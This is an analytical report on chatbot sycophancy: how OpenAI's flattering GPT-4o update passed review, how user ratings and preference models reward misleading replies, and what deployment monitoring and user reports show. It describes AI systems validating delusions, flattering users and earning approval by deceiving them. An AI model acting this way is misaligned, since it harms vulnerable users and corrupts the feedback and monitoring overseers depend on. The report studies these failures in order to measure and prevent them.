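Users' preferences may have shaped GPT-4o well before April. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted on a personal website, reports that OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on such choices reportedly improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If so, OpenAI had already seen that a model could become more popular without becoming much more capable.

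### How the update passed review

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

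| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users; also replies about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Approval ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
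| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff judging how the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |

None of the formal checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

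The two accounts differ on how clearly staff saw the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally before the launch but nobody entered it in the formal review.

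OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight, because the company was weighing testers' feelings against data from real users, and staff who overrule users on taste will often be wrong. But the data couldn't show whether the testers were right to worry, since a better model and a more flattering one should both win an A/B test on approval. If both would win about equally often, a win is no evidence about which one the company has built.

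Because OpenAI chose the users at random, the A/B test was still good evidence that HH itself made people like ChatGPT more and return more often. OpenAI could in principle use the same design to look for harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users of the old version had a serious delusional episode during the test, and 2 in 10,000 users of the new version did. OpenAI would need about 235,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both groups together would have been less than 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

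So running the test would have been a bigger obstacle than the number of users. Someone would have had to define an episode, look for episodes in the conversations and keep the test going for weeks, since Allan Brooks took 19 days to get out of his. The company would also have had to let the test run while some participants came to harm. Counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings avoids these difficulties, which is probably a large part of its appeal.

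### The rollback and the version that stayed

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked it, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

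In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It described the restored version, a late-March update known internally as GG, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

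Both crises began after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, and Eugene Torres turned to simulation theory that same month. If they were using the default model, they were talking to GG or a later version. HH was fully available for only about three days, while GG, the version OpenAI went back to, was the default for hundreds of millions of people.

The public complaints about HH worked quickly because its flattery was absurd. Anyone who proposes a soggy cereal cafe as a joke can tell that praise for it is worthless. A person who receives subtler praise for an idea they care about may see nothing to complain about. In March, before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were among the first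 signs of trouble, though they praised ChatGPT. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. The first promise matters most because it gives staff a way to stop a popular model.

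The plan in OpenAI's first post to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" is less reassuring. Measuring satisfaction after a month, for example, would help to catch harm that users had discovered by then, but it would miss harm to users who still believed the chatbot and so were still satisfied.

### What half a million ratings show

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, have the best data on this. Besides their main sample of Claude conversations, they analysed 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. They used a language model to pick out conversations with moderate or severe *disempowerment potential*, meaning the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average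 for all three kinds of distortion.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs of *actualised distortion*, meaning that the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, or to have made a judgement or taken an action at odds with their own values. When users had acted on the assistant's guidance, for example by sending a partner a message it had drafted, they often expressed regret, and approval was well below average. Approval was also well below average for distorted value judgements, though this result probably rests on few conversations, as the researchers found no such judgements in their much larger main sample. But when users had adopted a false belief, approval was above average. Some of these users had filed documents, ended relationships or moved house because of it, and most expressed no regret.

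This last result matters most for reversals. Users who find out that the assistant misled them can give it a thumbs-down, but those who are still misled think it helped and rate it accordingly, so ratings can be highest where the deception works best.

Average ratings can easily miss such harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80% of all ratings are thumbs-up, and that harmed users give a thumbs-up 40% of the time if they have noticed the harm and 85% of the time if they haven't. If a share *w* of the harmed users have noticed, their overall approval is 0.4*w* + 0.85(1 − *w*), which is below 80% only if *w* is greater than 1/9. If fewer than one in nine have noticed, the conversations that harmed people will get slightly higher ratings than the rest.

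The split in the ratings comes partly from the definitions, though. The researchers often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and people who write "it wasn't me" are likely to click thumbs-down. They recognised a false belief partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied people. The study's measures of harm and approval are therefore not independent. Still, its large set of real ratings contains many thumbs-up from people who appear to have been misled, and a developer who trains on those ratings will reward the replies that misled them.

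#### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

This sample includes only people who chose to give a rating. Sharma and colleagues suspect that users do so mostly when a conversation was notably good or bad, so the sample may contain too many of both. It also misses people who later regretted acting on a reply but never went back to the chat.

Each rating also applies to a whole conversation. A user might discuss a suspicion about a neighbour for 40 messages, ask for a letter to the landlord and give a thumbs-up because the letter is good. The rating then also counts in favour of the earlier messages about the suspicion.

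Nobody showed these users a different reply to the same message, so we can't tell from the data whether they would have liked a franker one just as much. They may have liked the assistant's patience or writing and tolerated the flattery. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues assigned replies at random but included no neutral version, so they can't answer this question either.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. The researchers compared the flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, during which both approval and disempowerment potential rose. Approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and averaged about 83% from June 2025, when flagged conversations became much more common. If every flagged conversation had come from those later months, their approval rate would have been about three percentage points above the overall average even if users liked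 them no more than others from the same months. Timing can't explain the low ratings for regretted actions, because it would have raised them.

Sharma and colleagues also asked whether subjects became more popular in the months when conversations about them became riskier. Over about 14 months, the correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are much weaker evidence than the ratings, because any two things that rise or fall steadily over the same period will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The researchers add that the pattern could appear even if users disliked disempowering replies in every subject, as long as they disliked them less in some than in others.

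### Whether a preference model corrects the problem

Developers can train chatbots on scores from a preference model instead of raw ratings, and they can train that model to reward honesty and safety as well as approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts, each a conversation that ended with a user inviting a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. A smaller Claude model, instructed to be as validating and directive as possible, answered each prompt ten times. The researchers kept the 360 prompts most likely to produce disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 graded whether each reply supported disempowerment.

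The test used *best-of-N sampling*, in which the preference model scores *N* replies and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger *N* approximates stronger training. If half of all replies are disempowering and *N* is 4, a preference model that always scores disempowering replies above the others will result in a disempowering reply 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, of the time. If it always scores them below the others, the rate falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If its scores are unrelated to whether a reply is disempowering, the rate stays at 50% for any *N*.

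Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Picking its highest-scored reply from larger and larger sets did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, so the broader training may have removed most of the pull towards telling people what they want to hear. But the model doesn't steer away from disempowering replies either. If a developer added a strong signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a model like this, the combination could favour disempowering replies, which resembles what OpenAI thinks happened in April.

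The paper's examples also show that the grades can be debatable. In one, a user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten all day and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating, but adds that the user knows their own body best and asks what sounds more doable. The grader counted the first reply as disempowering, and the preference model scored it at 0.838, against −0.139 for the second. Many people in that situation would also prefer the first reply, and they wouldn't obviously be wrong. Sharma and colleagues chose this example to show the preference model giving a disempowering reply the higher score, so it may not be typical.

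They also found that the grader sometimes gave different grades to replies that had no apparent differences. Such random mistakes tend to hide a real preference, so the flat result is only weak evidence that the preference model has none. The prompts were synthetic and chosen for difficulty, so the result doesn't show how the preference model scores replies to ordinary requests.

### People who keep coming back

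OpenAI increasingly relied on *retention*, the share of users who return each day, week or month, which covers all users and not only those who click to rate a response. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company began to track usage closely in early 2023, and that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, retention had become an important measure of success.

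In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI rejects time spent as a goal and says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This reasoning is partly right, since people can rate a tool highly out of politeness but don't usually keep opening one that does nothing for them.

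People also come back to things that are harming them. Brooks used ChatGPT for more than ten hours a day for three weeks, so by time spent or retention he would have looked like one of its most successful users. Once he understood what had happened, he had good reason to leave, which would have lowered both measures even though he was recovering. A student who cancels her subscription because she has learned what she needs lowers them too. Like ratings, time spent and retention depend on what the user believes about the assistant and don't measure what happened to the user.

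Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that measures success by usage will count many of the people it should worry about most among its best customers.

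OpenAI's later attempt to replace GPT-4o shows how hard it is to act on such worries. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. These users sincerely wanted a warmer model, and many of them may have been safe with it. But the change in tone they disliked was also what first made John Jacquez doubt his "cosmology".

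In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. So the company was again judging a less flattering model partly by how many people came back to it, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI was willing to make the model less safe to meet that goal.

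OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers kept their access. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% is still several hundred thousand people, and the figure doesn't measure how many of them GPT-4o was helping.

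## What can developers learn by monitoring conversations?

A company that runs a chatbot has users' conversations as well as their ratings. In March 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching those conversations for psychological distress, but by the end of the year both OpenAI and Anthropic had used language models to look for it in huge numbers of them. This *deployment monitoring* covers people who never rate anything, and it can detect a false belief even when the user is delighted with it. But it only works if a program can detect the problem from what people type.

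### How Anthropic's researchers sorted 1.5 million conversations

In the most detailed public account, Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations. Claude models analyzed them instead, following a method Anthropic developed called Clio.

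A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations in which disempowerment was hardly an issue, such as purely technical work. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers don't think an assistant should empower such users. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the researchers' instructions include an example of mild potential in which the assistant fails to correct a mistaken statistic. In a moderate example, a user thinks a neighbour is spying through the television, and the assistant agrees that this is "absolutely possible" and recommends unplugging it. In a severe one, a user wants to invest their life savings because they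 believe they can predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon, and the assistant calls this a genuine edge. The ratings had to take into account how often such things happened, how much was at stake, how confident the assistant sounded and whether the user pushed back, and to exclude role-play that the user knew was fictional.

Opus also rated four "amplifying factors": whether the user treated the assistant as an authority, was attached to it, depended on it or was in a vulnerable state. When it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it checked for signs that the distortion had happened.

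Finally, Opus wrote a short description of each relevant conversation, and software grouped descriptions with similar meanings into clusters. A model summarised each cluster, adding illustrative phrases that weren't exact quotations. In one cluster, users took technical glitches and coincidences as evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, asked "am I crazy?", and got replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". While developing the method, the researchers noticed that summaries did not always accurately reflect the conversations.

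To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. The conversations came from users who had sent feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. Opus matched the person's rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated everything "moderate" would be within one level unless the right answer was "none".

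The researchers tested Haiku on another 5,000 conversations with feedback. Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion, so the main results probably miss some cases.

### How often the signs appeared

The table combines rates from the paper with rates from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
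|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

Severe potential for harm appears in a small percentage of conversations, but the rate depends heavily on the severity threshold. For beliefs, including moderate cases raises the rate from 1 in 1,300 conversations to about 1 in 210.

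The line also matters for cases like Allan Brooks's. In one cluster, the assistant told users that they had made revolutionary discoveries in physics, mathematics or cryptography, with phrases such as "you've solved it" and comparisons to Einstein. This is very close to what Brooks says happened to him, but the cluster is rated moderate, so some conversations like his may fall outside the 0.076%.

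The moderate category also includes conversations that many people wouldn't worry about. In one cluster under distorted actions, users had Claude write complete news articles for publication online. The articles may be bad for readers, but it's hard to see how the users were disempowered by getting what they asked for.

Rates varied much more by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. (The description of the same chart on Anthropic's website gives roughly 9.5% for relationships.) The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

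Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Someone with a relationship problem will naturally ask "what should I do?", and the instructions treat a pattern of such questions as a sign of moderate potential. So the 8% includes people who asked for a lot of advice and may have received good advice. But signs of actual distortion were also more common in conversations about relationships, appearing in nearly 0.6% of them, compared with less than 0.1% of conversations about most other subjects.

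The clusters also suggest how beliefs become distorted. Most often, the assistant agreed with what the user already thought or was far too precise about something nobody could know, such as the chance that an ex-partner would call within ten days. It rarely made things up from nothing. Other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common topic. Users usually asked for confirmation and built on it, and in most clusters the distortion grew during the conversation. Distortion of value judgements and actions usually stayed at about the same level while the user kept coming back for another verdict or message to send.

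All four amplifying factors were correlated with higher rates of potential distortion, which suggests that a developer could use them as warning signs. Severe vulnerability was the most common factor, appearing in roughly 1 in 300 conversations. The correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the same model rated both the user's state and the distortion from the same text.

### Why the true number of affected users may be higher

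The last column of the table counts *actualised distortion*, which Opus could recognise only from remarks in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are likely a lower bound, because many affected people never realise anything went wrong, or never return to the chat to say so.

The results fit this explanation. Opus found signs of adopted false beliefs in about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. For actions, the proportion was about one in fifty. People who have just been convinced of something tend to say so on the spot, but someone who regrets sending a message has to come back to the chat to mention it. The absence of distorted value judgements probably also reflects a limit of the method, since people whose values have shifted under someone's influence will often think the new values are their own.

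However, missed cases make a figure a lower bound only if false alarms don't outnumber them. The researchers checked for false alarms less thoroughly, by adjusting the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have made many obvious mistakes when they searched a large dataset for those examples. This is reasonable, but having someone else check a few hundred flagged conversations would be stronger evidence. The true rates are probably higher than 0.048% and 0.018%, but nobody can say by how much.

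### Why the rate rose in 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers couldn't compare those from December 2025 with those from a year earlier. Instead, they used half a million conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps longer. Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer but had fallen by the end of the period.

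The rate climbed over several months rather than jumping when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out in May, so the new models are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, the models may have improved while people brought riskier conversations to them.

A growing share of the conversations was about relationships, health and similar matters, but this can't be the whole explanation either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users showed more signs of vulnerability over time, perhaps because they became more comfortable talking to Claude about their problems, or because different people were now giving ratings.

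Sharma and colleagues suggest another possible explanation that requires no change in risky conversations. As models improve, fewer users give a thumbs-down over code that didn't run, so every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of the ratings. As a rough estimate, suppose the rise in approval from 75.7% to 83.7% came entirely from such complaints disappearing. About 10 of every 100 original ratings would have vanished, and the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by about a tenth, so a rate of 5% would become about 5.5%. That looks too small to explain a sharp increase, though a change in who gives ratings could have had a bigger effect.

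The increase in the data is real, but it may not mean Claude became more harmful. The researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives estimates for a much larger product and counts users as well as messages.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
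|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics compared the first figure, 0.07%, with the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed. That works out to about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of users at more than 900 million in February, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put it at more than a billion in September. If the rate were still 0.07%, that would be at least 700,000 people. But OpenAI has since replaced its models, and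 it warned in the original post that its estimates might change significantly as its methods and users changed.

The two columns together imply that if people with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs. They probably send more than average, which would make the proportion lower. A program that checked only one of their messages would therefore usually find nothing wrong.

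OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. OpenAI looked for signs of trouble in the user, so its count includes a person in a manic episode even if ChatGPT gives them an excellent answer. Because mental illness is common in any large population, OpenAI's 0.07% would not be zero even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. Anthropic's researchers examined the interaction between the user and the assistant, and would count a healthy person whom Claude convinced of something false.

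OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 made replies that fell short of the company's standards 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% less common in conversations showing emotional reliance. These estimates come from recent real use, so they show how monitoring can help developers check whether a fix works outside the laboratory. But OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 30% to about 10%, or from 1% to about a third of 1%.

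The precision of such figures is also limited. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies in these conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The categories are debatable too. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article for clinicians, notes that some analyses make mental health conversations look extremely rare while others make emotional reliance look almost routine. It adds that most such use resembles everyday emotional conversation more than a request for help, so the figures depend heavily on whether venting about a bad day is counted.

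OpenAI's figures on how long people use ChatGPT should be read with similar care. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours at a stretch, and in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager stopped within five minutes. We can learn little about the small group with very long sessions from an average of under 15 minutes a day. We also can't tell how many teenagers would have stopped anyway without a comparison group that got no reminder.

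### How often a flag is right

Rare events are hard to detect even with a good classifier. Two numbers describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is *r*, the share of flags that are right is

*r* × sensitivity ÷ [*r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)]

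Suppose that 0.076% of conversations really do have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity. A million conversations then include 760 real cases, of which it flags 684. What else it flags depends on its specificity:

| Per million conversations | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 684 | 684 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,992 |
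| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 6% |

Even a classifier that is right about 99% of ordinary conversations would be wrong about 94% of the conversations it flagged. It would also give an estimated rate of about 1.1%, fourteen times the true rate. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

These accuracy figures are invented, and a check of 50 conversations is far too small to estimate the real ones. A classifier that raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations could still raise them in nearly 6% of all ordinary conversations. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%, someone would have to check about 3,000 ordinary conversations and find no false alarms.

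Using two models in sequence reduces false alarms, because a false alarm gets through only if both models make a mistake. Suppose a second classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks every flag in the right-hand column, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. About 616 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, so 86% of the flags would be correct. But Haiku and Opus are both Claude models and may well misclassify the same conversations.

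Small errors could still matter a lot in Anthropic's study. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, that alone would produce about 1,100 severe ratings. The real error rate may be much lower, and the cluster summaries describe plenty of conversations that would alarm most people. Many mistakes would probably be moderate cases rated one level too high, and those are not harmless. Still, the paper's margin of error for such rates covers only chance variation in the sample, not mistakes by the classifier.

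If a company only wants to know whether a new model is better or worse than the old one, false alarms may not matter much, as long as they are about equally common with both. They matter more when the company acts on each flag, for instance by interrupting a novelist or telling parents that their child may be suicidal. The company can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more real cases.

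An outside test of ChatGPT's alerts for parents may show what can happen when monitoring misses cases. The Korea Times reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media created more than a dozen test accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with ChatGPT's version for teenagers. Alerts to parents often came late or not at all, and came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI disputes the result, saying much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answers that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The sample is small, but this kind of test doesn't require access to OpenAI's logs.

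### From conversations to people

Even an accurate rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. If a million people each have 200 conversations a year with an assistant, and 0.076% of these conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs, there would be 152,000 such conversations a year.

If the bad conversations are spread independently across users, the chance that a given user has at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00076)²⁰⁰, or about 14%. About 141,000 people would then be affected, most of them by a single conversation. But if each affected user has 50 such conversations, 3,040 people are affected, or 0.3% of users. The same rate could therefore mean a brief problem for one user in seven or a serious one for one user in 330.

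These conversations are probably more concentrated among a few people than spread widely, because people who think they are being followed will return to the subject, and people who use the assistant only for code may never have such a conversation. But Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so their data can't show which is true. If the conversations are concentrated among a few people, the developer could try to find and help those people. If they are spread widely, improving the assistant's replies for everyone makes more sense.

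The same uncertainty affects projections to larger products. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The figure gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean that 76,000 new people have such conversations every day. The estimate also depends on other chatbots and their users resembling Claude and its users, which the researchers don't expect.

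OpenAI's figures avoid part of the problem because they count weekly users, but they don't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share over a year would also be 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%.

### What the logs leave out

Logs leave out whatever happens away from the keyboard. If Brooks had talked to Claude, a program could have read his whole conversation about pi, but it could have detected his lost sleep or his frightened son only if he had mentioned them. Practical harms are even harder to find this way. The Turkish students who learned less mathematics had polite, successful practice sessions, and a developer who loses an hour to an assistant may never notice, let alone complain. Anthropic's researchers also discarded most technical conversations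 before rating the rest, because they were looking for something else. The low rate for software therefore doesn't show that coding assistants rarely harm their users. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database probably wouldn't have counted, because it didn't distort his beliefs or values.

When someone stops using a chatbot, the company sees only an inactive account. It can't tell whether the assistant solved the person's problem, a relative took their laptop away or they are in hospital.

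A person may also use several chatbots, but each company sees only the conversations with its own. Brooks carried messages between ChatGPT and Gemini, so neither OpenAI nor Google had the whole exchange. In one of Anthropic's clusters, users who believed they had a cosmic mission cited answers from other AI systems as further evidence for it. Claude is also a small part of the market. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) gives estimates of 18 to 30 million users for Claude, and company figures of over 750 million for Gemini and over 900 million for ChatGPT.

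Mills Rodrigo blames "intentional opacity" at the large companies for much of what the public doesn't know. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised information about how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used it to make simulated users more realistic, and in August 2026 published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut situations, such as role-play about suicide. Logs can therefore help improve tests of models, even when they can't show what happened to the users.

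The most serious gap in detecting reversals is that Anthropic's method doesn't link chats from the same person. Someone may have fifty chats about spreadsheets in the spring and one about being followed in the autumn. The method would discard the first fifty and might flag the last. It can find conversations in which a user seems to be coming to harm, but it can't show how many of those users had first found the assistant useful. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in its safeguards, which work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss problems that build up over time.

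## What can reports from users, families and clinicians show?

Relatives and doctors can see much that isn't in a chat log, and they may remember what the person was like before they started using the chatbot. But their reports exist only because someone noticed a problem, suspected a chatbot and told someone else.

### The 185 reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, the support group that Allan Brooks works for. The group collected them between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026 through a form on its website, with one version for people who had been harmed and another for those close to them. It removed names and other identifying details before passing the responses to researchers at King's College London.

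The researchers started with 237 responses and discarded duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail. That left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. Parents, siblings and other first-degree relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand reports, and partners wrote 27. The Human Line's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and two other co-authors receive funding from OpenAI for unrelated research, so these outside interests at least don't all favor the same side.

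Pairs of raters with clinical experience read every account and marked each feature on a long list as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Morrin settled their disagreements, and the published percentages count only features marked "present". The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). They found loss of insight in 75 (40.5%), meaning that the person could no longer recognise that a belief might be a symptom. Of the 102 reports describing possible delusions, 56.9% involved grandiose beliefs, 34.3% persecutory beliefs, and 46.1% a belief that the AI was conscious.

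Reported consequences included social isolation in 56.8% of all 185 reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0%, admission to hospital in 21.1% and job loss in 16.8%. Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide. The raters judged that the chatbot had validated the delusional belief in 50 of the 102 reports with delusions, and had challenged the user's beliefs in only three of all 185 reports. The last figure is weak evidence that chatbots rarely object, because people reporting harm have little reason to mention the times when the chatbot did.

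Nobody checked any of this against medical records or chat logs. The raters also found delusions hard to identify from short accounts written afterwards. The usual measure of agreement between raters is *Cohen's kappa*,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of reports on which two raters agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 0 if they did no better than chance and 1 if they always agreed. For delusions they agreed on 70.8% of reports and kappa was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39%. The raw percentage can be very misleading. For harm to others, the raters agreed 93.5% of the time but kappa was only 0.27. Few reports described such harm, and two raters who nearly always choose "not mentioned" will nearly always agree.

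Disagreement on 29.2% of the reports left Morrin to decide whether to code a delusion as present in about 54 reports. Some of these disagreements may only have been between "possibly mentioned" and "not mentioned", which wouldn't affect the total. Still, a stricter or more lenient referee could have changed the 55.1% substantially.

### How many used the chatbot for practical tasks?

Companionship was the most common reason for use, at 20.0% of reports, followed by creativity or leisure (19.5%) and emotional support (18.4%). Work or education came up in 16.2% and administrative tasks in 7.6%. A report could include several reasons, and the paper doesn't give the overlap between work or education and administrative tasks, so between 30 and 44 of the 185 people (16% to 24%) used a chatbot for at least one of the two.

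Those percentages are probably too low, because the form for relatives had no question about reasons for use. Among the affected people themselves, 25.3% mentioned work or education, 12.6% administrative tasks and 31.6% companionship. Even these first-hand figures may undercount practical use, because someone whose life was upended by a spiritual revelation may not think to mention that they also used ChatGPT for routine tasks.

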